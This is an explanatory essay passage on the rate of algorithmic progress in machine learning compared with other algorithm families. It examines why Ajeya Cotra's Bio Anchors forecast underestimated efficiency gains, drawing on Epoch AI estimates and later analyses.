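The main argument for calling machine learning unusual is that its progress has been widespread and persistent. Image recognition, translation, language modelling and reinforcement learning all improved quickly, whereas nearly half of textbook algorithm families improved little or not at all. Researchers find rapid progress both when they retrain old models and when they fit equations to published results. This progress has continued for more than a decade, and newer estimates tend to be higher. For example, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate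 a sixfold yearly gain for recent models, equivalent to doubling every 4.6 months.

Repeated citations can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that efficiency has improved two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study. That range closely matches the confidence interval of 1.8- to 6.3-fold that Ho and colleagues published in 2024, so it should not count as separate support.

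On the other side, 14% of textbook algorithm families improved by more than 1,000% a year, or over 11-fold, which is faster than every machine-learning rate in the table. One such family concerns optimal binary search trees, which arrange a set of items so that the most common look-ups take the fewest steps. For a thousand items there are about 10⁵⁹⁷ possible trees. In 1971 Donald Knuth published a method that takes on the order of n² steps for n items, or a million steps for a thousand items. In the same year Hu and Tucker published a method for a special case of the problem that takes on the order of n log n steps, or about 10,000.

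A commenter on Grace's study cites an even more extreme example from verifiable computation, which lets someone check with little computation that another computer has done a calculation correctly. A conference talk described an improvement of 20 orders of magnitude in three years, according to the commenter. At a steady pace, that would be a doubling every 16 or 17 days.

These examples prove that machine learning's algorithms have not improved the fastest, but they are weak precedents for its progress. Each compares a usable method with one that nobody could have run on a problem that large, and each gain came in a few large jumps.

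Linear programming between 1988 and 1995 is a better precedent, because people used both the old and the new programs on practical problems. For those seven years, it improved as fast as language models have. This precedent and the results at fixed scale make it hard to argue that neural networks are inherently easier to improve than other software. Machine learning is still unusual in that several of its tasks have kept up such rates for so long, while their developers' compute and research effort also grew rapidly.

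### Cotra's forecast

The choice of comparison greatly affected one of the best-known forecasts of AI. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a report, often called Bio Anchors, estimating when developers could afford to train a transformative AI system, one that could change the world on a very large scale. She estimated how much training compute such a system would need, partly by comparing it with the human brain, and projected how fast effective compute would grow. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

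Cotra said that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay by Scott Alexander, reproduces her reasoning. She had three pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Time to halve the computation |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | 16 months |
| Mixed-integer programming, from the same paper | 13 months |
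| Grace's fields, as summarised by Paul Christiano | 13 to 36 months |

She did not examine Grace's study in detail, because it mostly predated the boom in neural networks and its results were hard to convert into halving times.

Cotra then lengthened the halving times, for reasons similar to Grace's warning about measurable qualities. The evidence came from narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which many researchers could work on directly. Nobody could measure progress towards a transformative system this way, so the compute needed for one would fall only as a side effect of other work. Such a system might also depend on separate advances in vision, language and movement. She chose a halving time of about two and a half years, an improvement of roughly 30% a year, and said that readers might reasonably adjust the figures differently.

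In 2025 John Crox compared this forecast, and Tom Davidson's later model based on it, with estimates from Epoch AI. Alexander reports that algorithmic efficiency had grown by about 200% a year, or threefold, instead of the predicted 30%. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. On a log scale, the error on algorithms accounts for about three quarters of the gap in effective compute.

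Errors in the growth rate compound quickly. Effective compute takes about 22 years to grow a trillion-fold at 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the predicted date for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) moved from 2043 to 2030. The 2030 date is still a forecast, so it cannot confirm that the corrected model is right.

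Cotra's adjustment explains only part of the error. Had she kept the 16-month doubling time for image recognition, she would have assumed growth of 68% a year. Over ten years, her 30% a year compounds to a factor of 14, 68% to about 180, and Epoch AI's threefold annual growth to 59,000. On a logarithmic scale, the adjustment accounts for about three tenths of the gap between her rate and Epoch AI's, and the rest comes from the evidence she started with.

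Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks at the frontier. The same paper already contained evidence of this: efficiency on translation had improved 61-fold in three years, or nearly fourfold a year. A single task was too narrow a basis for the forecast, even though the task came from the right field.

Cotra's figure is less obviously wrong as an estimate of algorithmic progress with fixed compute, since it almost matches the 31% a year that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* implies for small training runs. But she was forecasting what developers could do with rapidly growing compute, so the higher rate at the frontier was the relevant one.

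More recent forecasts start from the higher rate. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies yearly growth of 1.5-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from other growth in compute and threefold from algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold. This assumes that algorithms would keep improving threefold a year even if compute grew more slowly. If much of the gain from algorithms depends on scale, slower growth in compute would reduce the measured gain too, and a forecast that treats the two as independent would overestimate growth.
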